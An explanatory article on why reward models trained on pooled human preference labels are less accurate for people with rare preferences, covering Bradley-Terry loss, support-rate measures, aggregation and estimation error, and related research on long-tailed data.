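# How reward model accuracy degrades for rare preferences in the training population

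## What is a reward model, and what makes a preference rare?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response a numerical score. It learns from people's choices between responses to score the ones they preferred higher. The responses come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training a language model to give answers that people like takes far more judgments than people could supply, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and then use its scores in place of further human judgments. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

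The people who supply the judgments want different things. Some prefer brief answers and others thorough ones, and some want a chatbot to take a side on moral questions while others find that intrusive. A reward model can predict most people's choices well and still be wrong about a few people most of the time, because those errors barely lower its average accuracy. How often this happens to people with rare preferences depends on how we define "rare" and how we measure accuracy for a single person.

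### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical interface, in which an annotator converses with a model and picks between two candidate replies. Some interfaces instead offer a scale, such as a five-point scale that allows ties or an eight-point scale that doesn't, but developers usually reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Annotators can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for the method, they ranked between four and nine responses, and a ranking of four yields six pairs.

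Most annotators are paid workers recruited by a data vendor, though chat products also collect choices from their users by showing two answers side by side. Other AI models and automatic checks can supply labels too. In every case the label is relative, so when both responses are wrong, the chosen one is only the less bad of the two.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number, the reward $r$. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these numbers with choices. It sets the chance that a person prefers response A to response B at

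$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

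Suppose the model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), or about 73%. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same figures because the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a single reward can't be interpreted on its own.

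The formula includes a prompt and two responses, but no variable for the person comparing them. It assumes that each response has one underlying quality and treats disagreement between annotators as random noise around it. Few people believe this literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a messier process, appealing because it yields a simple loss. It also warns that the data do not fully determine the rewards for kinds of text they do not cover.

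Developers usually discard the record of who gave each label before they train a reward model. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which developers start with labels that carry an annotator's identity, merge the labels on each pair by majority vote or a similar rule, and fit one reward function to the merged labels. Other developers skip the vote and train on every label separately. Both methods are forms of pooled training, which fits one reward function to everyone's labels without tracking who gave them, and which tends to favour common views. A personalized reward model also receives information about the person, such as an identifier or some past choices, so it can give the same response different scores for different people.

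Developers use reward models mainly in the reinforcement learning stage. The language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because the score is only a proxy and training will exploit its errors. A simpler use is to generate several responses to a prompt and select the one with the highest score, either to train on or to show to a user. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data as a use. All of these uses depend on the reward model ranking responses in the right order.

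### What accuracy means, and what 50% means

Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, or how often it gives the chosen response the higher reward on preference pairs held out from training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of pairs with $r_{\text{chosen}} > r_{\text{rejected}}$, with a tie counting as half a success. The size of the difference between the two rewards does not affect the score.

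Random guessing between two responses is right 50% of the time on average, so a useful reward model must score above 50%, and a score of 60% is only 10 points better than chance. Malik and colleagues show the reward model one good response and three bad ones, which lowers the success rate of random guessing to 25%. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, reports both pairwise and four-way accuracy and notes that the four-way version is stricter, since one misranked response fails the whole item. If the three comparisons in such an item were independent and the model got each right 80% of the time, it would pass only 51% of items. Percentages from the two formats therefore should not be compared directly.

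A score of 50% means more for a single person than for a crowd. A model that scores 30% on one person's pairs has learned something close to the opposite of that person's taste, and reversing its rankings would give 70%. But a score above 50% does not show that the model has learned anything specific to that person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test set built from individual users' stated needs, explains that personal wishes overlap with general ones, such as a wish for clear structure, and a model can satisfy those with no information about who is asking. A ceiling of 100% is unrealistic because people contradict themselves when they judge the same thing twice. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9.

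### Four things that go by the name of minority

Papers on this subject use "minority" for a view that few people hold, for a person who gave few labels, for a demographic group, and for an unusual kind of text. These often occur together but need not, so evidence about one can't be applied to the others without an argument for doing so.

A rare preference, in the sense that matters most here, is one that few other people in the training population share. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) simulates a population of 500 users in which 5% like answers in a literary style. When a prompt asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt, these users prefer rhyming verse to a researcher's numbered list. The simulation gives every user 20 labeled pairs, so the 25 users who like literary answers contribute only 500 pairs in total, while the 300 who like an academic style contribute 6,000.

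A newcomer who has labelled only three pairs may still have a common preference, such as a liking for clear, correct answers. A pooled model will probably serve her well, because thousands of people who share her preference have already labelled pairs. A personalized model has to infer from her three choices that her preference is common. Dong and colleagues treat newcomers and minority viewpoints as separate problems, and test newcomers with 30, 100 or 300 pairs per user.

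Having rare preferences is different from belonging to a demographic minority, which researchers define by age, religion, ethnicity, country or a similar trait. A member of a small religious community may want the same help with a spreadsheet as everybody else, and so have a common preference on that prompt and on most others. The person who likes rhyming career advice may belong to the largest group in every census category. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, noting that the rarity of a person's preferences need not follow demographic lines and that datasets do not normally record it.

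In the last case, the text is rare even though the preference is common. Suppose a question about beekeeping is written in Scots, and every reader would prefer the same one of two answers. A reward model may still get the pair wrong because its training data contained few sentences of that kind. Razin and colleagues test something close to this by paraphrasing responses or translating them into another language, which changes the words but not which response is better. They separately test a change of subject to mathematics or code. Neither kind of test depends on annotators' tastes.

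These problems need different solutions. More labels from the newcomer would solve her problem, and more Scots text might solve the beekeeper's. Neither would help if two groups want opposite things and the model gives each response a single score.

### Measuring how rare a preference is

The most direct measure is the support rate, which Zhao and colleagues define for each user as the average agreement of all other users with that user's choices. Take a user $u$ who has labelled $m$ pairs in a population of $n$ people, and let $k_i$ be the number of other people who would rank the two responses in pair $i$ the same way as $u$. Then

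$$\mathrm{Supp}(u) = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

The denominator is the largest number of agreements possible, so the result ranges from 0, when nobody ever agrees with $u$, to 1, when everybody always does.

Five people and four pairs are enough to see it work. Each person has chosen response A or response B in every pair.

| User | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Agreements from others | Support rate |
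|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | A | A | 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 10/16 = 0.63 |
| Ben | A | A | A | B | 3 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 9 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| Carla | A | A | B | A | 3 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 7 | 7/16 = 0.44 |
| Dina | A | B | A | A | 3 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| Emil | B | B | A | B | 0 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 5/16 = 0.31 |

Each user can agree with four other users on four pairs, which makes 16 possible agreements. Nobody agrees with Emil on pair 1, only Dina does on pair 2, three people do on pair 3, and only Ben does on pair 4. Emil's support rate is therefore 5/16, the lowest of the five users.

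Computing this for real annotators requires several of them to have judged the same pairs. Zhao and colleagues simulate their users instead. In their version of the Personal-LLM dataset, each of 100 users is a set of weights on the scores of ten existing reward models, so they can calculate any user's preference on any pair. They call the 15% of users with the lowest support rates the minority and everyone else the majority. Minority accuracy and majority accuracy are the shares of held-out pairs that a model predicts correctly for each group. If each user has the same number of pairs, a 20-point fall in minority accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 3 points.

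In the population with literary and academic tastes, built from a dataset called DSP, support is instead the share of users who belong to the same preference type. A user who prefers literary answers thus has a support rate of 0.05. Average agreement rarely falls that low, because even people with unusual tastes share some choices with others. A support rate of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in Personal-LLM and DSP.

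Dong and colleagues use a simpler measure, accuracy under majority vote. They predict that every user will make the majority's choice on each pair, then count how often this matches a given user's choice. Anyone below 50% is a minority user. In the example, the majority picks A on every pair. That matches Ana's choice on all four pairs, Ben's, Carla's and Dina's on three, and Emil's on one, so Emil, at 25%, is the only minority user.

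The majority vote ignores how many people share a user's dissent. Ben and Carla both score 75%, but Ben has the higher support rate because at least one other person shared his one dissent, while nobody shared Carla's. Taking the lowest 15% always identifies some users as a minority, even in a population that agrees on nearly everything, whereas the 50% rule may identify none. In a very small panel, the vote also slightly inflates everyone's score, since each person's own choice helps decide the majority.

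Neither measure involves a reward model yet. To connect rarity with performance, Zhao and colleagues compute a model's accuracy for each user and fit a straight line through the points, with support rate on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical:

$$a_u = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{Supp}(u) + \varepsilon_u.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures how much accuracy rises as preferences become more common. At a slope of 0.5, accuracy is on average 5 points higher for a user whose support rate is 0.1 higher. If a reward model reproduced the majority vote in the example above, the slope would be exactly 2. A slope of zero means that the fitted line is flat, which also happens when a model is equally bad for all users, so the slope should be reported with the accuracy figures. Fitting the line to every user, instead of comparing two groups, avoids having to decide where the minority begins.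 It also reduces the effect of noise in each user's accuracy, which the simulation measures on 20 test pairs, so that a single pair changes it by 5 points.

Ordinary accuracy counts every pair once, so large groups can dominate the result. Macro accuracy averages the accuracy of each group with equal weight, so small groups count as much as large ones. *P-GenRM* (2026), which introduces a personalized reward model, uses macro accuracy for this reason. Its groups, drawn from a dataset of real conversations called PRISM, range from 18 to 930 samples. If a model were right on 80% of the largest group and 50% of the smallest, its ordinary accuracy over the two would be 79% and its macro accuracy 65%.

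Macro accuracy is noisy, because getting one more pair right or wrong shifts the smallest group's accuracy by almost 6 points. It also depends on how the researcher drew the groups. The groups in *P-GenRM* are clusters of users with similar inferred preferences, and their size is a count of samples, not of people. A small cluster may therefore reflect a rare preference or users who gave few labels.

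## Why does training on pooled preferences favour the common ones?

When a reward model is less accurate for a group, its members may have unusual tastes, have given few labels, or both. Aggregation error remains even with unlimited data, because one score cannot satisfy people who disagree. Estimation error comes from having too few labels and shrinks as people supply more. Training also produces gradient dominance, in which frequent and consistent labels move the model's parameters more than rare ones do, even when the model could represent both views.

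### One score for people who disagree

Consider a single pair of responses, A and B, and suppose that a share $p$ of all labels favour A. If the reward model gives A a probability $q$ of winning, its average loss on the pair is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this curve is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, which is zero only at $q=p$. Training therefore pulls the prediction towards the share of labels that favour A. When several groups supply the labels, that share is an average:

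$$\bar p=\sum_u \eta_u\,p_u,$$

where $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the labels and $p_u$ is the chance that one of its members chooses A. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that this weighted average minimises the pooled loss for any number of groups. The weights are shares of labels, so a group whose members label twice as much counts for twice as much.

Suppose one group supplies 80% of the labels and another supplies 20%. Everybody follows their own group's view 90% of the time and picks the other response the rest of the time. The groups agree on 60% of pairs and want opposite things on the remaining 40%. On a pair where they conflict, the fitted probability for the majority's choice is

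$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74.$$

This corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.05 in the majority's favour. Accuracy depends only on the sign of that difference, so an ideal pooled model ranks every pair as the majority does. It predicts 90% of the majority's choices, the most possible given how often people depart from their own group's view. For the minority, it is right 90% of the time where the groups agree and 10% where they conflict, for an overall accuracy of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%. Accuracy over all labels is still almost 84%.

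The model has learned correctly. It has unlimited data and the lowest possible loss, and 0.74 is the correct forecast for an annotator picked at random. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on calibrating AI judges to the spread of human opinion, defines the true preference on a pair as this average over annotators. The forecast is wrong only when a developer uses it to predict what one particular person wants.

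The minority's 58% accuracy depends on how often the two groups conflict. If they conflict on a share $c$ of pairs, minority accuracy is $0.9-0.8c$, whether the minority supplies 49% of the labels or 1%. In this simple form, aggregation error makes a group's accuracy drop suddenly when its share of the labels falls below half, and accuracy then stays level as the share shrinks further. If a group's accuracy keeps falling as its share goes from 30% to 5%, something else must be contributing.

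The larger group also wins only if its members are consistent enough. If the majority had chosen its own side less than 60% of the time on conflict pairs, the minority's 90% consistency would have tipped the average the other way. Merging labels by majority vote, a practice Dong and colleagues describe, works against the minority here. If five random annotators judge each conflict pair and the developer keeps only the label most of them chose, the majority's response wins 89% of the time instead of 74%. The ranking stays the same, but the data look almost unanimous.

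### A lower bound on the mismatch

Chakraborty and colleagues also turn the averaging argument into a lower bound. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, so a vector of weights $\phi$ describes the whole reward model. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that fit the pooled population and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that fit group $u$. Their Lemma 1 states that

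$$\lVert \phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. $D$ is the greatest length a feature vector can have, and $\eta_u$ is again the group's share. The term $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. It equals the total variation distance between group $u$ and a reference group, minus the largest such distance between the reference group and any group other than $u$. On a single pair, the total variation distance between two groups is the difference between their chances of choosing A. With only two groups there is nothing to subtract, so $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, which is 0.8 on a conflict pair in the example above.

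In the same example, the pooled prediction of 0.74 differs from the minority's own probability of 0.10 by 0.64. This gap is the numerator, $\epsilon(1-\eta_u) = 0.8 \times 0.8$. The gap for the majority is only 0.16. Dividing by $4D$ converts a gap between probabilities into a minimum gap between weights.

The factor $1-\eta_u$ changes little as a group becomes rarer. It is 0.50 for two groups of equal size, 0.67 at a ratio of 2:1, 0.86 at 6:1 and 0.91 at 10:1, and it cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore less than doubles between an even mix and a 10:1 mix, while minority accuracy in the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues fell from 70% to 42% over that range.

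There is no contradiction, because the lemma bounds the distance between weights, while accuracy depends on which response gets the higher score. Two sets of weights can differ greatly and still rank most pairs the same way, or differ only slightly and disagree on the pairs that matter. The "minority" in the proof is also the group whose choices differ most from the others', whatever its size. The lemma shows that a single reward function must fit a distinctive group poorly, but not how fast accuracy falls as preferences become rarer.

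### Three or more responses, and the Borda count

A reward model scores single responses, so its predictions on different pairs constrain each other. Suppose members of the 80% group prefer A to B and B to C, choosing the preferred response 90% of the time in each pair, and the 20% group has the reverse preferences with the same consistency. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so a majority member chooses A over C about 99% of the time. Averaged over the population, A beats B with probability 0.74, B beats C with 0.74, and A beats C with 0.79. But scores that match the first two probabilities imply 0.89 for the third. The lowest-loss compromise predicts 0.69, 0.69 and 0.84, which matches none of the three exactly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent some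 mixtures of such models.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* how such a compromise ranks the responses. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that pooled training with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average chance that a random annotator prefers the response to another one. In elections, the Borda count gives a candidate a point for every rival whom a voter ranks lower. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any value.

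The reason is that at the lowest loss, each response's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual ones. (A small penalty on large scores, which Siththaranjan and colleagues allow for, leaves the ranking unchanged.)

Their appendix contains an example with three responses, in which annotators fall into these groups:

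| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C 90% of the time, for an average of 65%. C averages 25%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although a majority prefers A to B. The fitted scores give A a 46% chance of beating B, when the true figure is 60%.

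The rule that the larger group decides the sign is exact when each pair of responses is treated separately, but only approximate when responses share a scale. Pooled training favours broadly acceptable responses, so a rare preference usually loses, but a divisive majority preference can lose too. Shirali and colleagues describe three equal groups choosing among summaries. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and one slightly favours medium length. Medium wins narrowly, with an average chance of being preferred of about 50.3%.

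The outcome also depends on which responses the developer samples. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups have different favourites. Raising the frequency of a third response, which is nobody's favourite, from 2% to 4% of the sampled alternatives reverses the ranking of the two favourites, even though the labellers and their preferences stay the same. The paper's analysis centres on direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but Shirali and colleagues note that similar reasoning applies to RLHF.

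Comparisons also contain little information about how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues imagine a response that 90% of people like slightly better than the alternative and 10% find offensive. On the values they assume, 56% of labels favour the offensive response, though its average value to the population is lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on these users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users a little but harms poorer students a lot. They also prove that no method can always recover average value from anonymous comparisons, because populations with different averages can produce identical labels. They warn that giving strong feelings more weight would also favour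 people with extreme views.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found similar averaging in an experiment with real language models. They trained reward models on a dataset in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness, so the labelling instruction stands in for the group. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The model trained only on helpfulness labels gave the harmful answer the higher score 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both.

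This result required changing the data, because the prompts in the original dataset revealed which instruction applied, and the combined model learned to follow each one on the right prompts. The context was hidden only after GPT-3.5 relabelled a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. Similarly, if people who like rhyming answers also write recognisably different prompts, a pooled model should be able to use that difference to serve them better than the 58% calculation suggests.

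### Too few labels from a small group

A developer who knows which group each label came from can avoid aggregation error by fitting a separate reward model to each group. The small group's model is then trained on the right preferences, but with little data. *Judging with Confidence* gives the variance of a share $p$ estimated from $m$ independent labels as $p(1-p)/m$. The typical error is the square root of this, so halving it takes four times as many labels. If a group chooses A 90% of the time on a single pair, 25 labels give a typical error of 0.06 and 100 labels give 0.03.

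The same square-root rule applies to a whole reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, state a bound for separate group models that they credit to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023). If rewards are weighted sums of $d$ known features, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\hat\theta_u-\theta_u^*\rVert_{\Sigma_u+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N_u}+\lambda B^2}.$$

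Here $\hat\theta_u$ is the set of weights estimated for group $u$, $\theta_u^*$ is the true set, and $N_u$ is the number of labels from the group. $C$ is a constant, $B$ caps the size of the weights, and $\gamma$ reflects how flat the logistic curve becomes for large reward differences. The $\lambda$ term comes from a small adjustment that keeps the distance measure well behaved, and it can be made negligible. The rest of the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$. The DSP simulation has 500 literary pairs and 6,000 academic ones, so the bound for a separate literary model is about 3.5 times as large as for an academic one.

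The subscript on the left means that the bound measures error mainly along the directions that the group's own data cover. If the literary users had labelled only career advice, the bound would offer little assurance about their taste in cooking instructions. Small groups are more likely to have such gaps in their data.

The square-root rule describes error in the weights. Accuracy can recover faster because a prediction is correct as long as its sign is right. In the 80/20 example, predicting a minority choice from another minority label on the same pair would be correct 82% of the time, compared with 58% for the pooled model. Using the majority of three such labels would raise this to 88%, close to the 90% ceiling. A real reward model's task is harder because it must predict choices on pairs that nobody has labelled.

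*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) finds a similar dependence on group size without fitting separate models. Its method learns one rule for choosing among a fixed set of responses, takes each user's group memberships as input, and uses one comparison per user. For every group, the paper bounds the average margin by which members could prefer another fixed mix of responses over the rule's choices. With $T$ users and a group share of $p_k$, the main term of the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{Tp_k}$, where $Tp_k$ is the expected number of users from that group. The number of groups has only a logarithmic effect.

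Guarantees of this kind are more informative about how error scales than about how large it is. With four possible responses, two groups, 10,000 users and 95% confidence, Brodkey and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 0.47 for a group with an 80% share and 0.98 for one with a 20% share. This is the result even with the more efficient of their two methods for choosing which pairs to ask about. Since no margin can exceed 1, the formula guarantees almost nothing for the smaller group, although 2,000 of its members took part. Actual performance may be much better.

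Some experimental evidence suggests that estimation error is a separate problem. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment with film reviews in which a majority wants positive text and a minority wants concise text. Each group had its own reward model, and training favoured whichever group was worse off. The minority's results still got worse as its share of the data fell, and it needed a share of roughly 20% to reach some parity with the majority. Averaging across groups cannot explain this, because the reward models were separate. However, the experiment scored the language model's text, so it is only indirect evidence about the reward models' accuracy.

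### Frequent labels dominate the gradients

A personalized reward model can score the same response differently for different people, so its best possible fit has no aggregation error. Zhao and colleagues still find that three such models are more accurate for users with higher support rates. They suggest that common preferences produce more frequent and more consistent gradients during training, and that these gradients can dominate the result even when the architecture allows for personal differences.

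In the 80/20 example, the model initially gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen, so each label pushes the reward difference by 0.5 towards the chosen response. A group's average push on conflict pairs is its share of the labels multiplied by how far its consistency exceeds 50%. The majority's labels therefore produce a push of 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.32 towards its side, while the minority's produce 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08 towards the other. If minority members followed their group's view only 70% of the time, their push would drop to 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04.

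A simple form of personalization uses a shared number $s$ as the reward difference on conflict pairs for majority users and $s+t$ for minority users, where $t$ is a correction that only minority labels affect. This model can fit both groups perfectly, with $s$ at about 2.2 and $t$ at about −4.4. If both start at zero and are trained by ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, the first step raises $s$ by 0.24 and lowers $t$ by 0.08, which moves the minority prediction 0.16 in the wrong direction. That prediction gets worse through the fourth step and doesn't have the correct sign until the thirteenth, while the majority prediction has the correct sign after the first.

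Given enough training steps, this small model works for every user. Real training often stops early. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, made only one or two passes through their data. Real models also share many more parameters between users, and penalties on the user-specific part can hold back the correction. None of this proves that gradient dominance causes the gap Zhao and colleagues observe. They infer this cause from the form of the loss and do not isolate it experimentally, and a shortage of minority labels could produce much the same pattern.

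One way to separate scarcity from gradient dominance would be to add labels from the majority while keeping the minority's labels fixed. If scarcity alone were the problem, the model's accuracy on the minority's preferences should hold steady, or improve where the groups share tastes. Under gradient dominance, it should fall, at least for a fixed amount of training.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a more extreme failure in a model that could represent several views. They study variational preference learning, which compresses a user's past choices into a list of numbers and feeds it to the reward model. On a dataset with four simulated types of user, the list carried no information about the user at any setting they tried. The reward model had learned not to use the list, so it was in effect a pooled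 model. Its accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for ordinary pooled training.

Kim and Kim diagnosed the problem by reversing every choice in a user's history. This markedly changed how a working model encoded the user, but had almost no effect in a collapsed model. They attribute the collapse to noisy feedback and to a reward model strong enough to fit most labels from the text alone. They did not test whether group size matters, so their result shows that a model able to represent several views can fail to do so, but not that rarity is the reason.

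### What each cause would call for

Reducing aggregation error requires information about the person whose preference is being predicted, used through either a personalized reward model or a separate model for each group. More labels from the same mix of people, or a larger model, would only bring the prediction closer to 0.74. Developers would also have to stop discarding the record of who gave each label. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users cannot be sorted into groups when they are anonymous and may each provide only one comparison. However, Shirali and colleagues derive a partial correction that requires only pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person.

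Reweighting changes which group bears the aggregation error but cannot remove it. In the 80/20 example, giving each minority label slightly more than four times the weight of a majority label would flip the model's preference on every conflict pair. The minority would then get 90% accuracy and the majority 58%, and overall accuracy would fall from 84% to 64%.

The natural way to reduce estimation error is to collect more labels from the small group, spread over the kinds of prompt it has not yet covered. Where those labels are expensive, a model can learn features from everybody's labels and use the group's own labels only to weight those features. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound for this approach that depends on the size of the whole dataset, whereas extra majority labels do not help a model trained only on the minority's labels.

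The case for reweighting is strongest when the problem is gradient dominance. In the two-number model, counting minority labels four times would cancel the initial push on $s$, and the minority's prediction would move in the right direction from the first step. Longer training would also help, unless the model starts to memorise its few minority labels. Because the model can predict both groups' preferences, majority accuracy need not fall in the end. If reweighting raises minority accuracy while majority accuracy holds steady, the model was able to represent both preferences but training had underfitted one of them. If majority accuracy on the conflict pairs instead falls by as much as minority accuracy rises, that points to aggregation error.

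## What does research on long-tailed data lead one to expect?

Machine learning researchers studied rare cases long before anyone trained a reward model. Their data is often long-tailed, meaning that a few kinds of case are common and many others are individually rare but together make up a sizeable share. In a collection of bird photographs, for example, most may show a few familiar species in ordinary poses, while the rest show unusual species, angles and lighting. Researchers have explained why accuracy falls on such rare cases, and they mostly recommend more data and larger models. Whether their findings apply to rare preferences depends on what is rare.

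### Why a model should memorise single examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on long-tailed data a model must memorise individual labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. Neural networks that classify images often fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they get only 50–80% of new images right. Standard theory treats this as a fault to prevent.

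Feldman models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, each with a frequency and a single correct label. One subpopulation might be photos of a particular bird species taken from below. The learning algorithm is not given the frequencies, and it often cannot predict a subpopulation's label until it has trained on an example from it. One example is enough for it to label the rest of that subpopulation.

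A subpopulation with frequency $f$ is missing from a training set of $n$ random samples with probability $(1-f)^n$. With 10,000 samples and a frequency of 1/10,000, this probability is about 37%. The subpopulation appears exactly once in another 37% of training sets and more than once in only 26%. A subpopulation ten times as common is almost never missing.

An example that appears only once may therefore come from an atypical subpopulation, with a frequency near $1/n$, or be an outlier that will probably never turn up again. In one of Feldman's examples, half the data come from subpopulations with frequency $1/n$ and half from subpopulations with frequency $1/n^2$. With $n = 10,000$, a typical training set contains about 1,840 examples that are the only one from an atypical subpopulation, and 5,000 outliers. Memorising the outliers gains almost nothing, but memorising the atypical examples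 gives the learner the right label for 18% of future cases. With two possible labels, guessing on those cases instead would lower accuracy by 9 percentage points. Since the learner can't distinguish the atypical examples from the outliers, the best policy is to memorise all 6,840.

Feldman also calculates the error for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and two labels, even the best learner has an error rate of 8.5%. A learner that does no better than chance on subpopulations with only one training example has an error rate 4 points higher.

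Smaller groups should have higher error rates, and limiting memorisation should widen the gap. Feldman compares a group that supplies 50,000 examples with one that supplies 10,000, where each contains 5,000 subpopulations and there are ten possible labels. The lowest possible error rates are 1.8% for the large group and 11.3% for the small one. A moderate limit on memorisation, which can result from compressing a model or protecting privacy, adds 1.5 percentage points for the large group and 3.5 for the small one. Everyone in this example agrees on the right label, so the small group does worse only because its data cover its subpopulations more thinly. Its error grows gradually as its data shrink, whereas aggregation error appears suddenly when a group's share of the labels falls below half.

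### A test on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on standard image collections. They define the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability that it does so after training on everything except that example. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs. Instead, they trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They trained each model on a random 70% of the training images, so for any image they could compare models trained with it to models trained without it.

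About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than the average image, although many of them were odd or mislabelled.

A more specific prediction is that a single memorised training image should help a model classify particular test images that resemble it. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which training on one memorised image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. When they removed the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Most of these test images depended on just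 one training image.

The most strongly linked pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which reflect how people collected the images more than a natural long tail. But over 80% of the pairs were more weakly linked, and most of those were similar-looking images from different sources. The experiment supports Feldman's account, and the effect reaches about 9% of test images in CIFAR-100 and 3% in ImageNet.

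### Rare facts in language models

Language models also struggle with facts that few documents mention. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted a training document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the number of documents was the cause.

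They estimated from the trend across BLOOM models that matching human accuracy on rare questions would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters. Later models did much better than this suggests. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the passages leading up to them. Gemini 3 Pro could supply 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth.

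The gap was wider when Gemini 3 Pro had to answer a plain question. It recalled 85% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering narrowed this gap from 21 points to 12.5, so much of what looked like missing knowledge was knowledge the model had stored but failed to recall.

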